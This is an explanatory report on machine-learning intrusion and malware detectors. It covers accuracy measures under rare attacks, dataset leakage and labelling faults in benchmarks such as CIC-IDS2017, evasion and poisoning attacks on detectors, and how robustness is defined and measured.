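# Accuracy, robustness, controllability and transparency in machine-learning intrusion and threat detection under attack

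## How learned detectors work and how attackers interfere with them

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a network or a computer and raises an alarm at signs of attack. Network systems examine the traffic between machines, and host-based systems examine the files and activity on a single machine. Malware scanners, which decide whether a file is harmful, do a closely related job. In a growing number of these products, a machine-learning model trained on past traffic or files makes the decision. A *detector* is such a model, or a system built around one, that labels traffic, files or activity as malicious or benign.

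People who write malware or break into networks can alter their attacks until a detector misses them, and some can also tamper with the detector's training data. Accuracy, robustness, transparency and controllability describe how well a detector copes with these attacks and how well its owners can work with it. Improving one of these properties sometimes worsens another. A common argument is that accuracy and robustness should come first because attackers work directly against them.

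### Signatures, anomalies and learned classes

The oldest method is signature matching. An analyst takes a recognisable pattern from a known attack, such as a sequence of bytes, and the system looks for that pattern in everything it inspects. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method has high precision (most of its alarms are real attacks) and few false alarms, but signatures go out of date quickly and miss attacks that nobody has catalogued.

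Anomaly detection models normal behaviour rather than attacks, and flags whatever departs from it. It can therefore catch an unknown attack if the attack changes behaviour enough to notice. It also flags a good deal of activity that is unusual but harmless.

A supervised classifier learns a boundary between examples labelled malicious and examples labelled benign. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four such classifiers on one public set of recorded traffic. Two combine many decision trees (Random Forest and XGBoost), and two are neural networks. For comparison, Zaro also trained two anomaly detectors on benign traffic alone. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds traffic unlike its training traffic poorly, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score.

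### One flow and one file, from raw input to alarm

In this invented example, which follows Zaro's processing, a login-guessing program contacts the remote-login service on another machine. The program sends 41 packets over 12 seconds, and the server sends back 38 in that time. A feature extractor reduces this traffic to a *flow*, which elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, describe as aggregated packet metadata without the payload. The flow is a row of numbers, or *features*. The duration is 12 seconds. The client's packets average 120 bytes and total 4,920, and the 40 gaps between them average 0.3 seconds. Other features describe the server's replies. Zaro's rows held 82 features after the removal of addresses, ports and timestamps. Those fields could have let a model learn which machine played the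 attacker in the recording.

The model turns the row into a single number, the *score*, such as 0.93. The detector raises an alarm when the score is above a set value, the *threshold*. Zaro ran each model on 20,000 benign flows held back from training and set its threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores, so about 200 of the flows scored above it. The *false-positive rate*, the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, should then be 1% as long as new benign traffic resembles those flows. On benign test flows, it was between 0.97% and 1.04%. When Zaro instead set the threshold on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic from the same five days of recording, the rate for the three models in that test rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%.

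Detection works in much the same way for a Windows program, such as a downloaded installer. The extractor reads the file without running it and records its size, the length of each section, how random each section's bytes look (compressed or encrypted code looks very random), which Windows functions the program imports and what readable text it contains. The resulting row may contain thousands of numbers, but the detector again reduces it to a score and compares that score with a threshold. An alarm often triggers an action, such as moving the file into quarantine, where nobody can open it.

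Most organisations check files against signatures before sending them to a model, because looking up a known pattern takes almost no computation. Static analysis, which includes the learned file model, comes next. Files that remain doubtful go to dynamic analysis, which runs them in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what they do. Human analysts review only what is still unresolved, because their time is the scarcest resource in the chain. Network defence is also layered; Ennaji and colleagues place intrusion detection beside firewalls, encryption and malware detection on hosts.

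This ordering affects how to interpret results for a model tested on its own. A file altered to look harmless to the static model may still behave in an obviously malicious way in the sandbox, so the whole system can detect a larger share of attacks than the model does, though how much larger has to be measured. The model also receives a different mix of inputs in deployment, because signatures remove well-known attacks before it scores anything. A laboratory test that includes those attacks is therefore easier than deployment.

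### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

*Evasion* means changing a malicious input so that a trained detector misses it, without changing the detector itself. In *poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the detector later errs in the attacker's favour. Backdoors are a form of poisoning in which the detector works normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker planted during training. Ennaji and colleagues consider evasion the more fundamental threat to network detectors because attackers have considerable freedom in shaping their own traffic.

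How well either attack works depends on what the attacker knows about the model. A *white-box* attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which change to the input lowers the score fastest. A *black-box* attacker has no such access and must probe it from outside. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, add the *grey-box* attacker, who knows part of the system. elShehaby and Matrawy assume such an attacker, who may know the learning algorithm but not which features the model uses.

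These labels are coarse. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) instead grades the attacker's knowledge and capability on each of five elements of the target, and argues that many published attacks assume more than an intruder could plausibly have. elShehaby and Matrawy likewise acknowledge that an attacker is unlikely in practice to know the algorithm or be able to query a network detector at will. But an attacker without such access can still practise on a substitute model, because malware altered to fool one model often fools others. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) notes this effect, called transfer, for malware classifiers.

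### Feature space and problem space

An attacker works with packets and files, which are converted into numbers before a model receives them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard formal description of this difference. A feature mapping φ turns a real object *z*, such as a program, into a vector of numbers *x*, so that φ(*z*) = *x*. The set of real objects is the *problem space*, and the set of vectors is the *feature space*.

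In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to the feature vector. Against a two-class detector, the attacker wants the δ that minimizes the model's score for "malicious" minus its score for "benign", subject to constraints Ω on which features may change and by how much. The attack succeeds once this difference falls below zero. Finding δ is a routine calculation for a white-box neural network, but the result is a feature vector, which the attacker cannot send across a network.

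Turning *x* + δ back into a working object is the *inverse feature-mapping problem*. For software, φ usually has no inverse: many programs share one vector, and some vectors correspond to no program at all. Nor is φ differentiable, so the attacker cannot simply follow the slope of the score back to the bytes. A problem-space attack therefore applies transformations to the real object, and Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that its designer has to specify:

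- which transformations are available (adding content may be possible where removing it is not);
- which behaviour the altered object must preserve, with tests to check it;
- what makes the result plausible to a person who inspects it;
- which ordinary preprocessing, such as stripping out unused code, the change must survive.

An *admissible change* is one that the attacker can make while the attack still works. Such a change usually affects more than one feature. For instance, adding content to a file alters both its size and its byte statistics, and some of these effects may move the detector's score in the opposite direction from the one the attacker wants. Pierazzi and colleagues call the features that change unintentionally *side-effect features*.

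A calculation might find that the login-guessing flow would score below the threshold if its duration were 6 seconds instead of 12 and its other features stayed the same. No traffic could have those features, because the client sent both the first and last packets, so the 40 gaps averaging 0.3 seconds must add up to the full 12 seconds. To get 6 seconds, the attacker would also have to halve the gaps. That would double the packet rate from about 3.4 a second to 6.8, and the detector may well score the faster flow higher. Other features are constrained for different reasons. The server determines the size of its replies. The destination port is easy to change, but the packets would then no longer reach the login service and the attack would fail. Random changes to protocol flags can break the connection or look anomalous to a protocol analyser, as *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense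 Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) points out.

Researchers have tried to define which features an attacker can change. Zaro lets the attacker alter the packets that leave the attacking machine and their timing, but treats the victim's replies and whatever the protocol software determines as fixed. This leaves 42 of the 82 features open to change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses three classes: features that the attacker controls directly, aggregates that the attacker can influence by repeating behaviour across many flows, and features that the remote host or the network determines. The two schemes classify some features differently. Zaro treats TCP flags (markers in the packet header that manage the connection) as fixed, while the other scheme lists source-side flag totals as directly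 controllable, so their robustness figures are hard to compare directly.

elShehaby and Matrawy go further and give each feature a score between 0 and 1 for how easily an attacker can move it in real traffic. The score is the geometric mean of five components. Addresses, ports and protocol identifiers get a zero on the first component, which makes the whole product zero. Another component falls as a feature becomes tied to others: with *c* correlated features it equals 0.5 + 0.5/2^*c*, so it starts at 1, drops to 0.75 with one correlated feature and never goes below a half. The floor is deliberate, since an attacker who changes traffic blindly, without following the model's gradient, has less to lose from correlations. The constants are the authors' choice and not measurements, but the score does put the idea into a form that others can test.

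Many published attacks were carried out only in feature space. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, describes one that produces a statistical feature vector with no account of how to generate matching malicious traffic. According to *SoK* (2023), another survey, unconstrained changes would yield "mostly harmless or impossible flows", with the odd realistic one by chance. Such results exaggerate the attacker's power. Feature-space tests can also understate it, because they usually cap the size of δ. The cap comes from image recognition, where the altered picture has to look unchanged to a person, a requirement that doesn't apply to network flows. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that a real attacker only has to preserve what the attack does, and may therefore make much larger changes than the cap allows.

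### Four properties and their neighbours

*Accuracy* is how well a detector separates malicious from benign inputs when nobody has altered them to deceive it. The *detection rate* (the share of malicious inputs that it flags), the false-positive rate and the *precision* (the share of alarms that are real attacks) measure different aspects of accuracy. Accuracy is easy to confuse with *calibration*, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. Calibration can change without affecting accuracy. For example, if a detector's scores lie between 0 and 1, squaring every score and the alarm threshold leaves the alarms, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. But a score of 0.9 becomes 0.81, and at least one of those cannot be the right probability.

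*Robustness* is how well detection holds up when attackers make admissible changes. *Generalisation* is performance on inputs unlike those in training, including entirely new kinds of attack. Zaro found that a detector can be robust without generalising well, though many authors treat the two as one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, four classifiers still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of known attacks under the strongest alteration tried within a realistic budget. Zaro then retrained each model with one attack family left out and tested it on that family. Average detection fell to 76.2% for Random Forest, 40.2% for XGBoost and below 26% for both neural networks. This is a preprint on benchmark traffic, but the gap appeared again on a second dataset and is far too wide to be noise.

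*Transparency* is how far a given person can learn how the detector works and why it gave a particular verdict. The definition refers to a given person because information that helps an analyst check an alarm may also help an intruder avoid the next one. An attacker given full transparency has white-box access. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish transparency (disclosure of the algorithm, the data and the test results) from explainability (an account of how an input produced an output), and complain that developers confuse the two. The definition used here covers both. Neither guarantees that the detector is right, since a wrong verdict can still have a clear explanation.

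*Controllability* is how far authorised people can set, limit, override, stop and reverse the detector's decisions and actions. Examples include raising a threshold, releasing a file from quarantine and going back to last month's model after a bad update. Controllability differs from *reliability*, which is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. A detector that never crashes but offers no way to undo a block is reliable but hard to control. *Efficiency*, the computing time and energy that each verdict takes, is also a separate property, but it limits all the others because a model too slow for the link it monitors has to skip traffic, however good its scores.

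### Three published lists

Other publications divide the subject differently. *A Unified Framework for Trustworthy Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Fawaz, Ayoub and Giordano, 2026) names eight dimensions for intrusion detection: reliability, robustness, adaptability, generalizability, interpretability, verifiability, security, and efficiency with sustainability. It is a short research plan that offers definitions rather than results. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics for AI of every kind. The standard ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO, 2023) extends an existing software quality model to AI systems. Unlike the EU AI Act, none of these is law.

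| | Fawaz and colleagues | NIST | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | a stated goal, but not one of the eight | part of "valid and reliable" | functional correctness |
| Robustness | robustness; security | part of "valid and reliable"; attacks come under "secure and resilient" | robustness, including adversarial inputs |
| Transparency | interpretability; verifiability | "accountable and transparent"; "explainable and interpretable" | transparency |
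| Controllability | absent | not a characteristic; shutdown and human intervention appear under "safe" | user controllability; intervenability |

"Robustness" is the term most likely to mislead here. ISO defines it as maintaining correct results "under any circumstances". NIST gives "generalizability" as a synonym, but Zaro's experiment undermines that equation. Fawaz and colleagues put adversarial changes under both robustness and security.

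Only the ISO list firmly includes controllability. The standard defines user controllability as how far a user can intervene, appropriately and in time, in what an AI system is doing. Intervenability is narrower and refers to an operator intervening in time to prevent harm or hazard. ISO still lists the standard's second edition as a draft. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, the European version of that draft, keeps the definition of user controllability word for word, moves the property from "usability" to "interaction capability", and specifies that the one who intervenes is a "controller", an authorised human or other external agent.

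Under the companion specification ISO/IEC TS 8200 (ISO, 2024), a system is controllable if it can show its state to the controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A detector that blocks traffic automatically fails the first condition if it keeps no record of what it has blocked. The operator can switch it off but may not know what to repair.

### What counts as a trade-off

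NIST remarks that accuracy and robustness "can be in tension", and ISO mentions a possible trade-off between efficiency, robustness and correctness. Neither says when a tension becomes a trade-off, so the term needs a stricter definition before evidence can test it. Robustness trades off against accuracy at a detector *d* if some available detectors are more robust than *d*, but every one of those is less accurate than *d*. This depends on which detectors are available, so a new detector can make the claim false.

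Some conflicts remain no matter what is added to *D*. Zaro's raw data contained feature vectors that appeared under more than one label, and Zaro discarded them because no detector could classify them correctly under every label. If a benign flow and an attack share the same vector, a detector must either raise a false alarm or miss the attack. Attackers can create the same conflict if admissible changes let them match the features of ordinary traffic exactly. This limit applies only to detectors that read just those features. A detector that also inspected packet contents might tell the two apart.

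Other conflicts arise from current models and data. Sanderson and colleagues report that preparing a model for adversarial attacks may raise accuracy when the training set is small, because it makes the model less likely to memorise its examples, but is likely to lower accuracy when the set is large. This conflict between robustness and accuracy therefore depends on the amount of data. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, Cresswell (2025) finds harmful interactions between every pair of fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty estimation. Cresswell was deliberately looking for harm and wrote about AI in general, so the paper is decent evidence that conflicts are common with current methods but weak evidence that they are unavoidable.

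Competition for budget is another kind of conflict. A security team with one engineer may have to choose between testing its detector against attacks and building a better screen for its analysts. The two are compatible, so a second engineer would end the conflict.

Three hypothetical detectors, each set to a 1% false-positive rate, show how to read a comparison. The *robust detection rate* is the share of all malicious inputs that a detector still flags after the strongest admissible attack tested.

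| Detector | Detection rate | Robust detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 40% |
| B | 92% | 75% |
| C | 90% | 60% |

B beats C on both counts, so on these figures nobody has a reason to choose C. A and B each beat the other on one. They form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of detectors that no other available detector matches on every property while beating on at least one. Moving from A to B gives up 6 points of ordinary detection for 35 points under attack. A firm that replaces C with B gains on both because C was a poor detector, which doesn't show that robustness can be gained without giving up ordinary detection. If a vendor then released a fourth model that scored 98% on ordinary detection and 75% under attack, it would replace both A and B on the frontier, and the trade-off between them would no longer matter.

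The frontier also depends on which properties the buyer counts. Suppose C is a short list of rules that an analyst can read in full, while A and B are large neural networks. If the buyer counts transparency, C is back on the frontier, but the buyer cannot tell from the table whether readable rules are worth giving up 15 points of detection under attack.

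## Accuracy when attacks are rare

Even a false-positive rate of 1%, the rate used to compare detectors A, B and C, can overwhelm analysts with false alarms on a busy network, because the detector scores thousands of benign events for every attack. Some common measures of accuracy do not reflect this problem at all.

### Six measures from one table

Every verdict has one of four outcomes. A *true positive* (TP) is an attack that the detector flags, and a *false negative* (FN) is an attack that it misses. A *false positive* (FP) is a benign event that it flags, and a *true negative* (TN) is a benign event that it lets through. The usual measures all combine these four counts:

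- plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- detection rate: TP / (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate: FP / (FP + TN)
- precision: TP / (TP + FP)
- balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign events let through: ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC): (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

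The MCC runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right. A detector that guesses at random scores about 0.

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day and 100 of them are malicious. The table compares three detectors on that traffic, including one that never raises an alarm.

| | Never alarms | 1% false-positive rate | 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
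| True positives | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| False negatives | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| False positives | 0 | 9,999 | 100 |
| True negatives | 999,900 | 989,901 | 999,800 |
| Plain accuracy | 99.99% | 99.00% | 99.99% |
| Detection rate | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| Precision | undefined | 1.0% | 49.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 99% | 99.5% |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Plain accuracy is useless here because it ranks the silent detector, which makes 100 mistakes, above the best detector in the table, which makes 101.

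Balanced accuracy reveals the silent detector's failure but barely separates the other two, although one raises a hundred times as many false alarms. Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, recommend both balanced accuracy and the MCC for intrusion data, but warn that balanced accuracy can mislead when one class is extremely rare. The MCC does better in this example, but it combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, so a buyer also needs the detection rate and the precision.

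### The base-rate calculation

The *base rate* is the share of events that are malicious. If the base rate is π, the detection rate *D* and the false-positive rate *F*, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*).

When π is tiny, the false-positive term dominates the denominator. Precision reaches 50% only when *F* falls to about π*D*, so the false-positive rate has to be roughly as small as the base rate. To reach 90% precision on the network above, a detector that catches 99 of the 100 attacks can raise at most 11 false alarms a day, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.001%.

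*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to intrusion detection. A journal version, *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection*, appeared in 2000. Axelsson introduces the fallacy with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, by the same arithmetic as in the middle column of the table.

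The paper's intrusion example is a site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer. Its machines write 1,000,000 log records a day, and Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day that each affect ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000. With a perfect detection rate and one false alarm per 100,000 benign records, two thirds of the alarms are real. If the detection rate falls to 70%, that share drops only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson therefore calls the false-alarm rate the limiting factor. A detector that catches half of all attacks can at most double its true alarms, whereas its false alarms can vary by a factor of a thousand.

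The base rate in that example is an assumption, as Axelsson acknowledges, and real sites will differ. Each intrusion in the example also leaves ten records, and the detector only has to flag one of them to expose the attack. If it caught each record with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, it would detect 97% of ten-record attacks. The owner could then raise the threshold a long way to reduce false alarms, even though the detector would miss many records. But records from one attack tend to resemble each other, so a detector that misses one will often miss the rest, and the real benefit is smaller than this calculation implies.

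### What false alarms do to analysts

The detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises 10,098 alarms a day. Assuming an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 105 eight-hour shifts. Two analysts working one shift each could check 192. A random selection of that size would include about two of the 99 attacks the detector flagged, so the detector and analysts together would catch about 2% of attacks, compared with 99% for the detector alone. Checking the highest-scoring alarms first would help if real attacks score higher than false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a detector would raise 199 alarms a day, and the same two analysts could check nearly all of them.

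This calculation assumes that analysts stay equally careful all day. Axelsson doubted this and believed that a security officer would quickly learn to ignore every alarm if only a small share were real, even with time to investigate them all. The paper adds that burglars consider daytime the best time to get past an ordinary electronic alarm, when false alarms have made the guards lax. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the 2025 announcement of an automated malware analyst, also describes alert fatigue, error and burnout among the company's experts.

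Neither source measured how often people dismiss a real alarm, or how that changes with precision. Axelsson left the question of what precision an officer would tolerate to future work. The claim that false alarms wear analysts down is very plausible, but these sources support it only with experience and opinion. Even without that claim, the workload false alarms create is reason enough to keep false-positive rates low.

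### How tests inflate accuracy

The precision reported for published detectors is often far above anything in the table, largely because attacks are more common in the datasets used. Attacks make up 61% of one dataset of mobile-network traffic that Subasi and colleagues used, so a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 61%. Attacks are about 27% of the flows in Zaro's test data. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 97% on that data, but 1% on the network with 100 attacks in 1,000,000 events.

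Researchers often summarise a detector with a *ROC curve*, which plots its detection rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, so the curve can look just as good when attacks are so rare that almost every alarm is false. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) recommends plotting precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, against detection rate instead. It adds that precision is also misleading if the test data contain an unrealistic share of attacks.

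Their paper is the main audit of the field. They checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, with two reviewers for each paper and a third to settle disputes. Every paper made at least three of the mistakes. In 90% of them, at least part of the data did not represent the real problem. In 73%, at least part of the work suffered from *data snooping*, which means training a model with information that it would not have in practice. The reviewers chose prominent papers rather than a random sample, so these percentages describe well-known work. All 49 researchers who answered a survey about their audited papers accepted that their paper might contain at least one of the mistakes.

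Random splitting is a common cause of data snooping. If one run of an attack tool produces 1,000 flows, a random split puts about 800 in the training set and 200 in the test set, and the model can pass the test by recognising that particular run. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) measured the effect on a recent benchmark of traffic from internet-connected devices. A tree-based model trained without machine addresses detected 93.7% of attack flows when flows were split at random, but 79.7% when each recording was kept entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

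Leakage greatly inflated the detection rate but barely changed the overall score. Roy and Minu used *macro-F1*, which combines precision and detection rate for each class and then averages the attack and benign classes. It was 88.1% with separate recordings and 88.0% with random splitting, because random splitting also raised false alarms. A reader who saw only macro-F1 would therefore have missed the inflated detection rate. With a smaller set of features, random splitting lowered macro-F1 by 4 points, but results varied so much between the three runs that this drop may be chance.

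A random split can also let a model train on data newer than its test data. A malware detector tested on files from 2024 may have trained on 2025 variants of the same programs, which no detector working in 2024 could have seen. Arp and colleagues call this *temporal snooping*. Training only on data older than the test data prevents it, but the recording must cover enough time for traffic to change. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review, calls for evaluation in time order and points to MAWIFlow, a benchmark with traffic samples from 2011 to 2021. Zaro's recording covers five days, which is far too short to show how a detector decays.

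### Shortcuts in the data

A model may also score well by learning patterns that come from how researchers assembled the dataset. Arp and colleagues built two collections of Android apps, each with 10,000 benign apps from Google's official store and 1,000 malicious ones. In one collection the malware came from Chinese app stores, and in the other it also came from Google's store. DREBIN, an established malware detector, caught 96.4% of the malware in the first collection and 84.6% in the second. Accuracy, the figure usually reported, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% and would have hidden most of this drop. The web address of Google's store was among the five features that counted most towards a benign verdict, so the model had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

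The time of recording can also reveal which traffic is malicious. Roy and Minu's benchmark contains benign background traffic recorded first, followed by each kind of attack in its own period. A tree-based model given only the behaviour of each flow had a macro-F1 of 92.6%. With the time of recording added, it reached 99.3%, because a tree can pick out the periods in which attacks took place. A linear model gained nothing, since it gives time a single weight and cannot pick out several separate periods. Adding the time helped most with ARP spoofing, an attack that diverts local traffic through the intruder's machine, where detection rose from 35.7% to 99.5%. These gains would not carry over to a live network, where every timestamp falls outside the periods the model has memorised.

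Models can also use machine addresses as a shortcut, because 99.5% of the attack flows other than ARP spoofing came from one computer. In the same experiment, the tree-based models and the neural network had a higher macro-F1 when limited to behavioural features than with all features. That average hid a total failure on *DNS beaconing*, in which malware reports to its operator through what look like ordinary lookups of website names. The models caught 27.8% of it with all features and none with behavioural features alone. Roy and Minu attribute the 27.8% to the models memorising the attacker's address. That is likely, but the behaviour-only models also lacked port numbers and protocol fields, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the address.

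Some test recordings contain attacks that are too conspicuous. Arp and colleagues re-examined a test of Kitsune, a detector built from many small neural networks. The test used simulated traffic from the Mirai malware, and all benign activity in the recording seems to stop when the attack begins. They compared Kitsune with a rule that only counts packets in ten-second windows and flags unusual counts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. Results on this recording therefore cannot justify using a complicated detector. Packet counting might not catch Mirai on a real network, where the attack would be a small part of the traffic.

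*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) found problems of this kind in all seven intrusion datasets it examined. In one, two kinds of feature (the protocol and the number of network hops a packet may still make) separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy, although neither has much to do with how the attacks work. In another, CIC-IDS2017, every denial-of-service attack, which tries to overwhelm a server with requests, targets the same web page, so the replies in 97% of the attack flows total about 11,595 bytes, a size that no benign flow has. A model with three simple features did as well on this traffic as a published neural network with 100.

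The same doubt applies to detectors that read system logs. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that simple models match or beat complex ones on many published benchmarks, and considers whether the models or the benchmarks explain this.

### Wrong labels and broken flows

CIC-IDS2017, the recording also used in Zaro's experiments, has had the closest scrutiny. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) traced several faults to the program that turned the recorded packets into flows. A TCP connection ends only after both sides have sent a closing signal, but the program ended the flow at the first signal. The few remaining packets became a new flow with the same label as the original. These fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset.

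The labels were also faulty because the dataset's makers marked a flow as an attack if it passed between the attacker's and victim's addresses during the attack period, without checking what it contained. Many flows labelled as web attacks carry no data from the attacker. One denial-of-service tool was meant to hold connections open but sent requests to close each one, so that attack could not work as intended. In total, Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the audit to the dataset's 2018 successor.

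After these corrections, scores rose to what Engelen and colleagues describe as the highest performance reported on this data. Wrong labels make a task harder because they penalise a model for correct answers, so these errors had not inflated the earlier scores. But relabelling does not make the attacks more varied, so a score near 100% on the corrected data may mean only that the model has learned to recognise one tool attacking one page.

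Cleaning a dataset can also leave very few attacks to test on. After Zaro removed duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from the corrected release, only 104 web-attack flows remained, against 1.4 million benign ones. The test set held 32 of the web-attack flows, so missing one more of them lowers the measured detection rate for web attacks by about 3 percentage points.

More recent work suggests that these habits persist. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports incorrect timestamps, undocumented gaps in recordings and duplicated entries, and finds that the documentation of most datasets doesn't discuss any limitations. Roy and Minu's 2026 benchmark still has one attacking machine and one period per attack.

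### A test on operational files

Microsoft's Project Ire gives some idea of how performance on a public benchmark differs from performance in daily work. It uses language models to operate decompilers, which turn a compiled program back into something like readable code, and then decides whether the file is malicious. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the August launch that Project Ire had a precision of 0.98 and a detection rate of 0.83 on public Windows drivers.

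The announcement also describes a harder test, on nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify and that were awaiting review by human experts. Microsoft reports a precision of 0.89, a detection rate of 0.26 and a false-positive rate of 4%. All the files were newer than the language models' training data, which rules out one form of leakage. However, Microsoft ran the test itself, and it says that only expert review can settle whether such a file is malicious, so the figures are only as reliable as the experts' judgement. Microsoft's *Project Ire*, an undated project page, gives only the driver results.

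A detection rate of 26% is much less discouraging here than for a whole antivirus product, because every file in the queue had already defeated the other tools. The precision needs more caution because it depends on how common malware was in the queue. The three published figures imply that about 55% of the files, or roughly 2,200, were malicious. Ire would have caught about 580 of them and raised about 70 false alarms. Earlier stages had removed the easy cases and left a queue in which malware was common. If only one file in 100 had been malicious, with the same detection and false-positive rates, precision would have been about 6%.

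## Robustness to evasion and how it is measured

Detection rate, precision and other accuracy measures predict a detector's performance only if future inputs resemble the test data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, argue that this condition fails against an adaptive attacker, because nobody can predict which attacks will arrive or how they will differ from the data collected beforehand. They recommend simulating attacks before deployment, starting from an explicit description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

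### A formal definition

Let *z* be a malicious file or flow, and let *M*(*z*) be the set of everything that the attacker can turn it into through admissible changes, including *z* itself. A detector with score *s* and threshold *t* robustly detects *z* if

*s*(φ(*z′*)) > *t* for every *z′* in *M*(*z*).

An attacker needs to find only one version of a flow that the detector misses. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the login-guessing flow scores 0.93. Slowing the program down lowers the score to 0.85, and sending longer messages lowers it to 0.83, so the detector still catches the flow after either change alone. If both changes together lower the score to 0.76, the detector misses that version and so does not robustly detect the flow, however many other versions it catches.

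Resistance to random noise is a much weaker property than robustness to evasion. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would almost certainly miss the failure, since their chance of revealing it is just under 0.1%. An attacker doesn't test at random and may find the failure directly.

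Generalisation to new attacks is a separate property. A new kind of attack is usually not an altered version of anything in the test set, so it lies outside *M*(*z*) for every *z* tested. This explains how Zaro's classifiers could be robust without generalising well.

### Attack success rate and robust detection rate

The *attack success rate* is the share of originally detected malicious inputs that evade detection after the attacker changes them. If the detection rate without changes is *D* and the attack success rate is *a*, then

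robust detection rate = *D* × (1 − *a*).

The inputs that the detector missed from the start remain missed, because the attacker can send them as they are.

Two new hypothetical detectors, again called A and B, have the same false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 attacks, A detects 950, or 95%. When attackers alter their inputs, 60% of those 950 get through, which leaves 380, a robust detection rate of 38%. B detects 850 of the original attacks, but only 10% of those get through after alteration, which leaves 765, or 76.5%. B therefore detects about twice as many attacks as A once attackers alter their inputs, even though it detects fewer unaltered ones.

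A low attack success rate is not enough to judge a detector by. If a detector catches 10% of attacks and evasion never makes it miss any of those, its attack success rate is zero, but it still misses the other 90%.

Publications also calculate the rate differently. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count a success only if the model classified the original input correctly, while others do not. Counting malicious inputs missed from the start as successes, and dividing by all malicious inputs, raises A's rate from 60% to 62% and B's from 10% to 23.5%. The robust detection rate is the same under either convention, so it is the safer figure to compare.

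### What the result depends on

The false-positive rate has to be fixed before robustness is measured, because lowering the detection threshold makes any detector harder to evade. In the extreme case, a detector that flags everything has a robust detection rate of 100%.

The set of changes an attacker is allowed to make matters just as much. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) tested Android detectors against attacks on feature vectors and attacks on real apps. Retraining a detector on the feature-vector attacks did not make it robust enough to the attacks on real apps. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside the limits a defence claims to cover may be useful research but does not refute the claim.

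In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) divide the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a small secret that, like an encryption key, is easy to replace. A detector that is robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to a black-box attacker who can make the same changes, but the reverse does not hold.

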